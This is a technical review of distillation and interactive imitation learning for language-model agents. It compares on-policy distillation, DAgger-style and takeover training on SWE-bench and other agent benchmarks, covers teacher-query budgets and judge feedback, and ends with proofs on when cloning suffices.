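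A teacher with a higher test score can also be the worse choice. In experiments by Li and colleagues, a 1.5-billion-parameter student closed more than 80% of the gap to an RL-improved teacher of the same size, but learned nothing from a 7-billion-parameter teacher that scored slightly higher. They then made the RL-improved model the student. It fell back to roughly its level before RL when trained under the 7-billion-parameter teacher, even though that teacher had started out slightly better than the student. Using the student's own earlier version as the teacher gave almost the same result. The student seems to adopt the teacher's way of working, whether or not that improves it.

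The scores are noisy even when the teacher suits the student. In a randomly chosen pair of one correct and one incorrect answer, the incorrect one gets the higher average score about a quarter of the time. This was true of both the teacher that helped and the larger one that didn't. Since the average advantage can't be positive, the method also keeps correcting answers that are already right, merely because the teacher would have worded them differently.

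One remedy, used by a method called OPDVR, is to check the final answer and keep only positive scores in correct answers and negative scores in incorrect ones. Song and Zheng report that reversing this rule made results worse. Another remedy is to trust the teacher less on problems it can't solve itself. *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers* (2026) describes a way to do this with student answers and teacher scores collected only once. The student first trains on problems the teacher solved. The method then measures how this training changed the probability of each token in the student's answers to problems the teacher failed, and uses the changes to weight each answer. Adding these weights improved results by up to 2.7 percentage points. The method took about 22 GPU hours, compared with 36 to 48 for methods that keep generating new answers.

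Song and Zheng report that Ding and Zhang (2026) raised a more basic doubt, about how much the teacher contributes. They updated the student on only the 20% of its tokens to which it had given the lowest probability, and it did as well as with ordinary on-policy distillation. They then replaced the teacher's scores on those tokens with a fixed penalty, and the student still did about as well. In that setting, much of the gain may have come from the student learning to avoid its own unlikely choices, which doesn't require a teacher. They tested only the version that scores sampled tokens, and the result may not hold for much larger students.

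## DAgger and AggreVaTe for software-engineering agents

An agent that repairs a codebase may act for 80 turns, and every turn becomes part of the input to the next. If a cloned student has a 5% chance on each turn of doing something its teacher would not have done, its chance of completing 40 turns without a departure is $0.95^{40}$, or about 13%. Some departures are errors, such as editing the wrong file. Others are harmless in themselves, such as reading the tests before the source code, but they still produce a history unlike those in the training data.

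Even if a coding agent undoes a bad edit, its mistaken reasoning stays in the transcript. Covariate shift should therefore hurt more for coding agents than in driving, where the camera view looks normal again once a vehicle is back in its lane. Researchers mostly test on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 human-checked GitHub issues in which the agent must change the code so that hidden tests pass.

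### How far a cloned student drifts

Lauffer and colleagues measured the drift directly. They took a 7B and a 32B student that had both cloned Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and had the two students and their teacher attempt the same 10 bugs 50 times each. At every turn, a text-embedding model converted the whole transcript so far into 4,096 numbers, with similar transcripts getting similar numbers. The team then fitted a Gaussian distribution to each model's transcripts at that turn and computed the Fréchet distance between student and teacher:

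$$d^2 = \lVert \mu_S - \mu_T \rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_S + \Sigma_T - 2(\Sigma_S \Sigma_T)^{1/2}\big)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average transcript and $\Sigma$ describes the spread around it. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Random subsets of the teacher's own transcripts stayed close to each other, so ordinary variation between runs doesn't explain the gap. In *Training Robust Multi-Turn LM Agents with On-Policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer reports that the 7B and 32B students drifted by similar amounts, so using a larger student doesn't seem to prevent the drift. The measurement covers only ten bugs and doesn't distinguish harmless changes of approach from harmful ones.

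### Letting the teacher finish the job

In December 2025, Lauffer and colleagues proposed a remedy called *on-policy expert correction*. The student works on a bug alone until a random turn between 0 and 30. The teacher then takes over the codebase and the transcript and finishes the task. It is not told that another model wrote the earlier turns. The run enters the training set only if the final patch passes the tests, and the loss covers only the teacher's turns.

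In one such run, the student had to fix a bug in a tool that checks YAML files. It spent 29 turns reading a few source files in chunks, starting again when it reached the end. The teacher then took over, reproduced the bug with a short script and fixed it. With the 32B student and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the teacher, 62.3% of these runs passed the tests, compared with 36% when the student worked alone.

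The table shows what the 32B student gained from different training sets.

| Additional training data | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|
| None | 31.2% |
| 2,000 full teacher runs | 34.4% |
| 3,000 full teacher runs | 36.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 961 full runs | 39.0% |
| 961 takeover runs and 2,000 full runs | 40.0% |
| Takeover training with repetitive runs left in | 36.4% |
| Takeover training with loss on the student's turns too | 31.8% |

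The reported relative gain of 13% over cloning compares 39.0% with 34.4%. When both methods use about 3,000 runs, the gain is 11%. For the 7B student, whose teacher was a 32B model trained by cloning Claude, the relative gain was 14%, and the best model reached 20.8%. The absolute scores are less impressive than the gains. SWE-smith-LM-32B, a model trained only by cloning, had already scored 40.2% according to its developers, although Lauffer and colleagues measured only 36.4% when they ran it.

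Runs that passed the tests were not always good demonstrations, because some bugs were easy enough for an agent to fix even after it had been stuck in a loop. Lauffer and colleagues therefore also discarded runs with three identical actions in a row or at least 20 file reads in a row, which made up 8.5% of the 7B student's runs and 3.6% of the 32B student's. Leaving them in cut the 7B student's score on SWE-bench Lite, a related benchmark, from 17% to 11%, below the 13.3% it had scored without any of this training. A long series of nearly identical actions has a large effect on the loss, so a few bad runs can teach the student to repeat itself.

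Training on the student's own turns erased nearly all of the benefit at 32B but made no difference at 7B. The timing of the takeover had little effect. Three small training sets with takeovers at turns 0–6, 7–15 and 16–30 gave scores of 31.0%, 32.4% and 32.6%, a range of eight tasks out of 500.

### Mixing teacher and student turn by turn

In a takeover run, control switches to the teacher once, and the teacher produces all the states after that. In *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (May 2026), Li and colleagues stay closer to the 2011 algorithm. Each of their five rounds works as follows.

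1. Draw 512 bugs from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bugs with tests.
2. At every turn, ask the teacher for its next action and record it as the label.
3. With probability $\beta_i$, carry out the teacher's action. Otherwise, carry out the student's.
4. Discard runs that end without a valid patch. The patch doesn't have to pass the tests.
5. Train the student for three passes on the teacher's labels from this round.

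The teacher's share of the turns is $\beta_i = \max(0.6,\ 1 - 0.2(i-1))$, which gives 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. If the student chooses to open the wrong file at turn 12, the agent opens it, but the label for that turn is the action the teacher would have taken. At turn 13 the teacher's history includes the wrong file, and the teacher labels that situation too.

Their AggreVaTe-style variant switches from student to teacher once per run, like Lauffer and colleagues' method. The student takes the first 0 to 40 turns, and the teacher completes the run. Longer student openings become more common over training. The teacher also labels the states in the student's opening, whereas takeover training leaves them out of the loss.

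The students were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher was Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. The scores cover 466 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, because the other 34 wouldn't build.

| Training | 4B student | 8B student |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning (SFT) | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
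| AggreVaTe-style | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger-style | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger-style training scored highest at both student sizes and on 100 held-out SWE-Gym bugs. At 4B, its 3.9-point lead over on-policy distillation is about 18 tasks. A score near 27% on 466 tasks has a standard error of about 2 points, so the order of neighbouring rows could easily change if the experiment were repeated. But the results at the two student sizes agree, which makes the overall pattern more credible.

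The setup may have put the baselines at a disadvantage. Cloning used only the 684 teacher runs that passed the tests, while the DAgger-style student could use up to 2,560 runs. Reinforcement learning used only 293 tasks. More data alone probably doesn't explain the DAgger-style student's advantage over cloning, because Li and colleagues also compared the methods at matched numbers of samples. On a 100-task subset, the cloned 4B student peaked at 20% and then fell to 19%, while the DAgger-style student reached 26%.

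On-policy distillation started without first training the student to clone the teacher, a step developers usually include. The DAgger-style schedule includes this step because the teacher takes every turn in the first round. The untrained 4B student submitted a patch on only about half of the SWE-bench tasks, so the filter for valid patches probably removed many early distillation runs. At 3,000 samples, distillation had reached 13% on the 100-task subset and DAgger-style training had reached 20%. Starting both methods from the same cloned student would show how much of DAgger-style training's final lead comes from distillation's slow start.

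### Divergence and types of failure

Li and colleagues measured how closely the 4B students matched the teacher on the students' own runs. They sampled one run on each of 100 bugs and averaged the reverse KL divergence over the student's tokens. The cloned student's divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10 early in training, then rose to 0.126, so more training on the teacher's states had made it a worse imitator in the states it reached itself. With DAgger-style and AggreVaTe-style training, the divergence stayed near 0.10, about 20% below the cloned student's final value.

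The covariate-shift explanation predicts this pattern, but the scores fit that explanation less well. In the later DAgger-style rounds, the teacher still takes 60% of the turns, so the chance that the student takes any given five turns in a row is $0.4^5$, or 1%. A loop of 29 turns like the one in the YAML example would practically never occur. The AggreVaTe-style student controls far longer stretches but scored lower. On-policy distillation, in which the student takes every turn, scored lower still. Exposure to the student's own states may help most when it is limited and the teacher can still correct the run.

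Claude Opus 4.7 sorted the failures by type. The untrained 4B model submitted a patch on 52% of tasks, while every student trained by a teacher submitted one on at least 97%, so cloning is enough to teach an agent to submit a patch. Syntax and runtime errors made up 20.3% of the cloned student's failed patches and 15.9% of the DAgger-style student's, or roughly 71 runs compared with 52. The AggreVaTe-style student had the lowest share of patches to the wrong file, at 15.7% compared with 23.8% for the cloned student.

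Li and colleagues also report that repetitive loops account for 44.3% of the runs in which the distilled student submitted no patch, while the main cause for the DAgger-style student was running out of context. This is weak evidence, because only about seven of the distilled student's runs and ten of the DAgger-style student's ended without a patch.

### Which guarantees are lost

Both methods need only a black-box teacher. Lauffer and colleagues used one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Li and colleagues used an open-weight teacher, but their DAgger-style method doesn't require one.

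The methods do not meet most of the conditions of the proof that Ross and colleagues gave in 2011. That proof relies on retraining on all the data gathered so far, whereas Li and colleagues train on a fresh batch each round. It also requires the teacher's average share of the turns to shrink towards zero. In Li and colleagues' training, that average is 72% over five rounds, and it could never approach zero because the share has a floor of 60%. Removing runs without a valid patch also changes which states the student is trained on, because it gets no labels for the situations in which it failed to finish.

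The takeover method departs further, and Lauffer and colleagues acknowledge that it loses the no-regret guarantee because the teacher produces all the states after the switch. They collected the runs from a fixed version of the student, so the openings become outdated as the student trains. The test filter also keeps only openings from which the teacher recovered.

One practical reason to let the teacher take over and finish the task is that a test suite can check a completed patch but not a single corrective action. Alternating between models can also force the teacher to reprocess the history at each query, whereas a takeover requires this only once.

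The AggreVaTe-style variant resembles the original algorithm even less. The 2014 algorithm learns from the cost of each action, but Li and colleagues' variant records no costs and weights every label equally, so a disagreement over a variable name counts as much as one over which file to edit. In exchange, each run yields dozens of labels instead of one.

### The objection from SCoRe

Lyu, Wang and colleagues argue in *Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2026, first appeared in 2025) that DAgger doesn't suit language-model agents. They write that it requires a correction at every step, although many actions prove right or wrong only later, through a tool's output or the final result. It also treats the teacher's corrections as always right, but a language-model teacher makes mistakes.

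SCoRe instead lets the student finish first. If the answer is wrong, the teacher reads the whole run alongside the correct answer, finds the earliest error and replaces that one step. The student then continues from the corrected step, with up to five corrections per task. A run enters the training data only if the student eventually succeeds, which helps check the teacher's corrections. Reinforcement learning follows, starting from the point just before the error.

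Lyu and colleagues prove that the student's extra cost is at most $H\epsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $\epsilon$ is the rate at which the student and teacher disagree in states the student reaches. This is the 2011 bound $uT\epsilon$ with $u = 1$, so it assumes that a mistake adds at most one step's cost to the total, which is implausible for an edit that breaks the build.

On eight tests of mathematics and question answering, a 7B student averaged 43.0 after cloning, 46.1 after training on corrected runs and 52.3 after reinforcement learning, compared with 51.1 for its 72B teacher. Two thirds of the improvement over cloning came from reinforcement learning. On harder search tasks with an 8B student, cloning averaged 22.8, on-policy distillation 24.2, corrected runs 25.4 and the full method 30.5. Lyu and colleagues did not test DAgger, and none of their tasks involved repairing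 a codebase.

Errors that appear late are less of a problem for DAgger than they seem, because the teacher chooses the next action from the current state rather than judging the student's last action. If an edit at turn 12 looks reasonable and a test fails at turn 20, the teacher can respond to the failed test at turn 20. The label at turn 12 may still be poor, since the teacher didn't know what would follow either, but the student gets an example of recovery.

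Teacher error is a more serious concern, and it was common in Li and colleagues' experiment. Their teacher passed the tests on only 684 of the 2,338 training tasks, or 29%. Since the DAgger-style method keeps failed patches, many of its labels, perhaps most, came from runs that didn't fix the bug. The method still beat cloning trained only on successful runs, so even the failed runs probably contained useful steps.

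*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) tests the effect of filtering by training students on teacher takeovers with and without the failed ones. Discarding failures changed accuracy by −0.25 points on HotpotQA, a question-answering test, and by +1.21 points on ALFWorld, a simulated household. Both 95% confidence intervals include zero. An outcome check like SCoRe's can therefore reject useful steps. It can also accept harmful ones, since the repetitive runs that damaged Lauffer and colleagues' students had all passed the tests.

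### Later tests

These experiments are small by the standards of late 2026. The students had at most 8 billion parameters in one paper and 32 billion in the other, the teachers were much weaker than frontier models, and all the tasks were bug fixes. Three later papers extend the evidence in different ways.

Gao, Zou and Marttinen (2026), in *Beyond On-Policy vs. Off-Policy*, separated who produced the history before a turn from who wrote the turn itself, two choices that other comparisons often mix. They trained three models of 8 to 14 billion parameters in four settings, including web shopping and office work but not programming. Student histories with teacher actions, the pairing that DAgger uses, gave the highest success rate in 10 of 12 cases. The DAgger pairing's lead over teacher histories with teacher actions ranged from −0.6 to +3.9 points. Student histories with student actions had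 the lowest success rate in every case, 3.6 to 14.4 points below the DAgger pairing.

Gao and colleagues also examined the histories the teacher was responding to, and found an uncorrected error in 83 to 85% of the sampled student histories, compared with 14 to 19% of the teacher histories. The teacher recognised a smaller share of the errors in student histories, which gives Lyu and colleagues' objection some support, but it dealt with the errors it recognised about as often as in its own histories. Students trained on the DAgger pairing were the best at recovering when the researchers restarted them in the middle of a failing run. The teacher was a copy of the student with written guidance on how to solve the tasks, so a separate, stronger model might behave differently.

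*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* includes 70 command-line tasks, which are closer to programming. On these tasks, adding teacher takeovers to an 8B student's training data raised its score by 5.4 points over the best result from cloning alone, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 10.4. The gain was 0.5 points on HotpotQA, where the interval excluded zero, and 1.1 on ALFWorld, where it included zero. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026), the teacher takes over only after the student has produced a complete solution, then demonstrates how to check it and, if necessary, repair it.

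The closest test on SWE-bench itself is *SWE-OPD* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used a much stronger student. Its starting model, Qwen3.5-9B, already solved 57.9% of SWE-bench Verified, nearly twice the best score of Li and colleagues' 8B student. Training it to clone a 27B teacher's runs lowered the score to 54.8%. On-policy distillation raised the score to between 60.5% and 61.7%, depending on the loss. The order was the same on SWE-bench Pro and on a multilingual version. He and colleagues kept the teacher's failed runs in the cloning data and didn't try filtering them out, so the drop may overstate the weakness of cloning.

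They also found that distillation on runs collected once from the initial student improved it on all three benchmarks, using 416 GPU hours instead of 1,024. Outdated openings may therefore matter less to the takeover method than the theory suggests. But distillation can still produce bad behavior. When they trained a 106-billion-parameter model on fresh runs with one of the two losses, it began to repeat itself severely while the loss kept falling.

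None of these papers repeats the turn-by-turn mixing of Li and colleagues on software tasks. In the work of He and colleagues, the teacher scored the student's actions instead of replacing them, which may do less harm to a student that is already competent. *SWE-growth* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses replacement more sparingly. Its student clones verified teacher repairs only for tasks on which all its own attempts failed, then continues with reinforcement learning. It remains untested whether teacher labels at every turn would help a student that starts near 58% or lower its performance, as cloning did.

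## Spending a limited number of teacher queries

At the prices worked out earlier, labelling every turn of 10,000 bug fixes with Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $16,000 to $48,000. GPT-6 Luna would label the same runs for about $300, or $700 if it also wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning per turn. At that price, there is little reason to use the methods that robotics researchers designed to save human experts' time, since $300 pays for only three hours of a programmer's work. The methods become worthwhile again when the runs are long or the student is good enough to need an expensive teacher.

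### Short takeovers

*A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* measures how much a student gains from each dollar or token of teacher output. As in Lauffer and colleagues' method, the teacher takes over from a cloned student at a random turn, but here it acts for only a fixed number of turns and doesn't have to finish the task. The final student trains on both the demonstrations and the takeovers. The basic version keeps every takeover, regardless of its outcome.

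For each benchmark, the table gives the shortest takeover that clearly beat the initial clone and at least matched the best result from collecting more demonstrations.

| Benchmark | Turn limit | Student and teacher | Turns per takeover | Gain over initial clone | Gain over best clone | Teacher cost against best clone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions answered by searching Wikipedia) | 5 | Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-235B | 2 | 1.6 points | 0.5 points | 20% lower |
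| Command-line tasks | 32 | Qwen3-8B, GLM-4.6 | 3 | 7.7 points | 5.4 points | 83% lower |
| ALFWorld (household chores in text) | 50 | Qwen2.5-0.5B, Qwen3-8B | Until the end | 4.0 points | 1.1 points | 5% lower |

The 83% saving is large mostly because the extra demonstrations achieved so little. Going from 1,520 command-line demonstrations to about 11,400 raised the score from 11.4% to 13.6%. Adding 760 three-turn takeovers to the first 1,520 demonstrations instead raised it to 19.1%. If all demonstrations cost about the same, the takeovers cost as much as 450 more demonstrations. In ALFWorld the case for takeovers is weak, because the saving is small and the lead over the best clone could be due to chance.

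Single-turn takeovers did not improve the command-line student, which scored 11.3%. Three-turn takeovers cost only 11% more in total. Caching makes the later turns cheap, but the teacher must first read the student's history, which is a switching cost like the one in LazyDAgger's formula for a human supervisor. DAgger can also share that reading when it labels every turn of a run, but these experiments took only one starting point from each run, so they don't show how that would have compared.

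Letting the teacher continue to the end of the task added little on HotpotQA and the command-line tasks. In ALFWorld, limiting the teacher to five turns used 22% fewer teacher tokens than letting it finish and scored 1.8 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. Limiting it to three turns scored 3.8 points lower than letting it finish, which is probably not due to chance.

Skipping the runs in which the student had succeeded was the cheapest way to save queries, and it cut the total teacher cost by 30% on HotpotQA and 42% in ALFWorld. Accuracy fell by 0.5 and 1.4 points, respectively, but dropping the late turns of the remaining takeovers recovered most or all of the loss. Checking the outcome after the takeover saves only training time, because the developer has already paid for the teacher's turns.

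On HotpotQA, however, limiting teacher queries could save very little money. In a cost comparison with reinforcement learning, 3,000 one-turn takeovers cost $0.67, while retraining the student took 15 minutes on an eight-GPU machine, or $5 at the assumed rental price. No run exceeds five turns, so labeling every turn would have cost at most about $3.35, even without caching. Training on the larger dataset would also have taken longer, but any selection scheme that took an hour to build would still have cost more than it saved.

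### Early mistakes and the turns after them

A random switch point will often fall where the student needs no help. *PivotOPD* (He, Chang and colleagues, 2026) looked for better switch points in ALFWorld, where a program with full knowledge of the household can compute the shortest way to finish the task from any state. It calls an action a pivotal mistake if it makes the shortest route to completion longer or the task impossible. Across three models, 59% of failed runs contained a pivotal mistake, and the first typically came between turns 8 and 12 of 30.

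They then replayed 72 of these failures by an 8B model. When the program corrected the first pivotal mistake, success rose from 8% to 59%. When it left the mistake in place and chose the next two actions, success reached 58%. Two well-chosen actions can rescue many runs, which fits the good results from short takeovers. However, a language-model teacher won't choose as reliably as a program with complete information.

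Most environments have no such program, so in PivotOPD's training the teacher reads each finished run along with its outcome, picks a few suspicious turns, and names a better action for each, as well as actions for the next few turns. To keep the teacher's output short, a copy of the student that has been told the action writes the reasoning for it. In 78% of failed ALFWorld runs, at least one of the turns the teacher picked was within one turn of a true pivotal mistake, at least twice the rate for random turns.

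Combined with reinforcement learning, the method beat the strongest of 13 baselines by 5.5 points in ALFWorld with a 1.7B student. On SWE-bench Verified, it raised another student's score by 3.2 points, compared with 0.2 for ordinary on-policy distillation. These gains don't measure savings in queries, because the teacher still reads every run. If runs are short and the teacher is cheap, having it label every turn during that same reading might cost little more, but the labels would then draw on later parts of the run that the student can't see when it acts.

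### Can the teacher solve this one?

The older robotics gates, such as those in SafeDAgger and ThriftyDAgger, trigger a teacher query when the student seems likely to struggle. This approach assumes that the teacher can do the task, which is reasonable when the teacher is a person threading a ring over a peg. But a language model may fail at the task it is asked to demonstrate.

Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When and What to Teach*, built a gate for this problem. Their student, a 3B model, works through a stream of web tasks and gets one attempt at each. When it fails, the gate looks up the 10 most similar past failures for which it called the teacher, GPT-4o, and estimates the teacher's chance of success:

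$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i w_i\, y_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$y_i$ is 1 if the teacher produced a usable run that time and 0 if it didn't, and $w_i$ is larger for more similar tasks. The system calls the teacher if $\hat p$ reaches a threshold (0.30 or 0.35, depending on the benchmark) or if the system has seen too few similar tasks to judge. The teacher starts the task from the beginning, so its run doesn't show how to recover from the student's mistakes.

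If the teacher succeeds, a filter shortens its run and the student's failed run to three or four turns. The filter keeps the teacher's actions that the student was least likely to take and the failed run's actions that the student is most likely to repeat. In one task, where the student had to enter a word beginning with "Gua" and ending with "uam", it kept the teacher's use of the autocomplete menu and the student's premature clicks on "submit". The student then trains on the shortened pair with a preference method, DPO or SimPO, which makes the teacher's run more probable relative to the failed one.

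The first result in each cell comes from calling the teacher after every failure and training on full runs, and the second comes from using the gate and filter.

| Stream and training method | Tasks solved at first attempt | Teacher runs | Student training compute (10¹⁵ operations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniWoB (125 tasks), DPO | 37.5 → 40.5 | 87 → 65 | 16.7 → 8.5 |
| MiniWoB, SimPO | 44.5 → 40.5 | 76.5 → 63.5 | 10.9 → 5.9 |
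| TimeWarp (150 tasks), DPO | 41 → 39 | 105 → 76.5 | 60.3 → 20.4 |
| TimeWarp, SimPO | 50 → 46 | 97.5 → 77 | 38.0 → 19.9 |

The student solved 30 and 14 tasks without teaching, and the teacher alone solved 84 and 73. Cloning the teacher's successful runs hardly helped, with 29 and 17 solved, so most of the benefit seems to have come from the contrast with the failed run.

Zhang and colleagues describe the success rates as comparable and stress the average reductions of 23% in teacher calls and 52% in student compute. But success fell in three of the four comparisons, and the best result on each stream came from calling the teacher after every failure. With SimPO, using the gate and filter meant 13 to 20 fewer teacher runs and about four fewer solved tasks, though the loss on TimeWarp is within the spread between repeated runs. On MiniWoB, where a successful teacher run averages about three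 turns, calling the teacher every time was the better choice unless a solved task is worth less than a few such runs.

The gate also selects only moderately well. When the team replayed 111 recorded failures, 40 of which the teacher could solve, the gate called the teacher 85 times and found 35 of the 40. The same number of random calls would have found 31, so random selection could have achieved most of the saving. The gate could save more calls on longer tasks or with a teacher that fails more often.

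In software, the decision to query the teacher can wait until the run has ended and the student is known to have failed, because a web page or codebase can usually be restored to an earlier state. A robot has to request help before it hits something, so its gate must act on a prediction.

### A demonstration or a judgement

In *Policy Improvement using Language Feedback Models*, Zhong, Misra and colleagues (2024) tested whether GPT-4's output was better used for actions or for feedback, with a limit of 100,000 tokens for each method. The 770-million-parameter student had already cloned several thousand demonstrations in each of three environments: ALFWorld, the simulated experiments of ScienceWorld, and Touchdown, where an agent follows directions through Street View images described in words.

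In the first method, GPT-4 chose the next action in states the student had reached, and the student trained on those actions as well as the demonstrations. In the second, GPT-4 listed the helpful steps in 20-step stretches of the student's runs. A small *language feedback model* learned to reproduce these labels, then marked the helpful steps in new runs without further calls to GPT-4. The student then trained to imitate the steps marked in its own runs.

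| Training | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | Touchdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the demonstrations | 62.6% | 45.8% | 57.5% |
| Adding GPT-4's actions | 56.0% | 39.0% | 58.0% |
| Adding actions GPT-4 chose in batches, after the run (DAgger) | 55.2% | 22.5% | 50.2% |
| Adding steps marked by the feedback model | 64.1% | 47.1% | 59.7% |

Feedback beat cloning by 1.3 to 2.2 points in every environment, while GPT-4's actions made the student worse in two of them. The main reason is probably that GPT-4 was bad at choosing actions. Acting alone, it completed between 1% and 3% of the tasks, far fewer than the student it was correcting. It could still recognise a useful step, and a person who checked a small sample agreed with 78% to 100% of the steps it marked. Recognising a useful step also doesn't get harder as the number of possible actions grows, and ScienceWorld offers about 1,900 at a typical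 step. The result is good evidence for asking a teacher for judgements when it can't do the task itself, but it doesn't show that this is the better choice when the teacher can.

Using the same number of output tokens also doesn't mean spending the same amount of money. In ScienceWorld, 20 steps of history take roughly 5,000 tokens and an action takes 6. If an output token costs five times as much as an input token, input makes up more than 99% of the cost of each action. The 100,000 output tokens would cover about 17,000 actions, each with its own history to read, whereas the team sampled at most 10,000 stretches for feedback. Each reading also produced judgements on up to 20 steps, so judgements probably had a larger advantage in dollars than in output tokens. Buying more of GPT-4's actions would not have been worthwhile at any price, because they lowered the score.

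A judge can also be too weak. When Llama 2 was the judge, more than half of the steps it marked in the checked sample were unhelpful, and the student's score in ALFWorld fell to 56.0%, below plain cloning. In ScienceWorld the student reached 47.0%, almost the same as with GPT-4, so it is doubtful that accurate verdicts produced the small gain there.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds a similar gap between judging and acting in a teacher that can do the task. On mathematics problems that a 4B teacher usually solved, its success rate was 82% when it started from the beginning. The rate fell to 29% when it continued from late in a student's wrong solution, and about half of the failed continuations ended in the student's wrong answer. But 73 to 81% of the errors the teacher listed in the student's text were real, regardless of how likely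 it was to finish correctly. The test didn't measure how many errors the teacher missed.

In CriticOPD, the paper's method, the teacher reads a wrong solution alongside the correct answer and lists the errors with short fixes. The student rewrites everything after the last error, and the teacher scores the new text. With a 1.7B student, average accuracy on six mathematics tests rose from 50.1% with ordinary on-policy distillation to 54.7%. When the teacher wrote the new ending itself, accuracy was 0.7 points lower, which is close to the variation between training runs. Replacing the critique and answer with a vague comment lowered accuracy by only 1.5 points, so a good part of the gain may come from making the student try again from the right place.

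On short solutions like these, it is practical to critique every failure, because the extra reading takes little compute compared with training. A critique is better than a demonstration only if the student can act on it. A bare verdict is more limited still, because the judge can only approve something the student has done. At the pivotal turns that He and colleagues examined after ordinary on-policy distillation, the student gave the right action a probability below 1%. A judge would rarely see that action to approve it, whereas a teacher that knows the action can name it in one query.

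### Buying a program instead of answers

A language model is too slow to correct a robot arm 20 times a second. Werner, Chu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, avoided the delay by having Llama 3 70B write the teacher as a Python program before training began. The model splits a task, such as unplugging a charger, into steps, then writes code that computes the arm's next movement and checks when each step is finished. All the queries go into writing that program, and each label afterwards takes only the computer time needed to run it.

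In this system, called LLM-iTeach, the program compares the direction of its own movement with the student's at every time step. If they differ by less than 20 degrees, the student's action goes ahead and enters the training data as approved. Otherwise the program's action replaces it. The table shows average success on four simulated tasks. All three methods began with 10 demonstrations, and the results for the human-taught method, CEILing, come from the earlier paper on it.

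| Training | 100 episodes | 400 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloning the program | 85% | 88% |
| LLM-iTeach | 85% | 93% |
| CEILing, with a human teacher | 91% | Not tested |

Werner and colleagues conclude that language models can teach as effectively as people. At 100 episodes the human teacher was ahead by 6 points, although results varied enough between runs to make this lead uncertain, and LLM-iTeach needed four times as many episodes to reach a similar level. The extra episodes are worthwhile in a simulator that runs unattended. The largest gap was in closing a microwave, where LLM-iTeach reached 70% after 100 episodes and the human-taught student reached 92%. LLM-iTeach always aimed for the handle, while a person knows that pushing any part of the door will close it.

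LLM-iTeach also includes a small test comparing corrections with approval. Students that received only approval learned nothing beyond their first 10 demonstrations. Those that received only corrections reached about the program's own level of 89%, and those that received both exceeded it. Approval probably helped by keeping the student's own harmless variations in the data.

Asking everywhere clearly took the fewest resources here, since a gate would have saved no queries. But the program needs exact object positions from the simulator, which a real robot may not have, and it must be able to do the task. It stacked three blocks successfully 36% of the time, and its student did so 10% of the time after 400 episodes.

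## Proofs about when asking the teacher helps

DAgger-style training and on-policy distillation beat cloning in most of the comparisons above. Yet in 2024 Foster and colleagues proved that, under the theory's usual assumptions, querying a teacher can't improve on cloning in general. Later papers proved that querying does help when one of those assumptions is dropped, so the practical question is which of them fails for language models.

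### Cloning without a penalty for length

In the simplest version of the theorem, the student chooses its policy from a finite set $\Pi$ that contains the teacher's own policy (realizability). The teacher is deterministic, meaning that it always takes the same action in a given state. The total reward of a rollout lies between 0 and $R$, and $J$ now stands for expected total reward, so higher is better. After cloning $n$ of the teacher's rollouts with the log-loss, the student satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

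$$J(\text{teacher}) - J(\text{student}) \le 8R\,\frac{\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

The horizon $H$ does not appear in this bound.

If every policy in $\Pi$ is deterministic too, the proof takes only a few lines. Consider a policy that disagrees with the teacher at least once in a fraction $p$ of the teacher's rollouts. It matches all $n$ recorded rollouts with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is at most $e^{-pn}$. The chance that any policy this bad survives is therefore at most $|\Pi|e^{-pn}$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ shows that a policy that fits all the data has, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

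$$p \le \frac{\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Cloning can find a policy that fits all the data, because the teacher's own policy does.

The proof must then move from the teacher's rollouts to the student's. If the student and teacher start in the same state and meet the same chance events, their runs are identical until they first disagree. The probability $p$ of at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether the student or the teacher is in control. A run without a disagreement earns what the teacher would have earned, and a run with one loses at most $R$, so the student falls short by at most $Rp$ on average. Covariate shift adds nothing to this bound, because it begins only after the first disagreement and the bound already allows for losing the full $R$ on any run with a disagreement.

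With a million policies, $\delta = 0.01$ and 1,000 demonstrations, $p$ is at most 1.8%. If the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, the student's success rate is at most 1.8 percentage points below the teacher's, whether the task takes 10 steps or 10,000.

### What happened to the quadratic bound

If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then $R = H$ and the new bound grows linearly with the horizon. The older $T^2\epsilon$ bound is still correct for a given per-step error rate $\epsilon$. The problem was combining it with a separate worst-case estimate of $\epsilon$.

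Suppose rollouts have 100 steps and the student disagrees with the teacher somewhere in 1% of them. The student loses at most 100 steps' reward in each of those rollouts, or one step's reward per rollout on average. If it disagrees only once in each bad rollout, $\epsilon$ is 0.0001 and $T^2\epsilon$ is also 1. If it disagrees at every step of those rollouts, $\epsilon$ is 0.01 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, which is far too pessimistic. The older bound is loose in this case because $\epsilon$ includes every error in the few bad rollouts, but the bound treats those errors as if they were spread over many rollouts.

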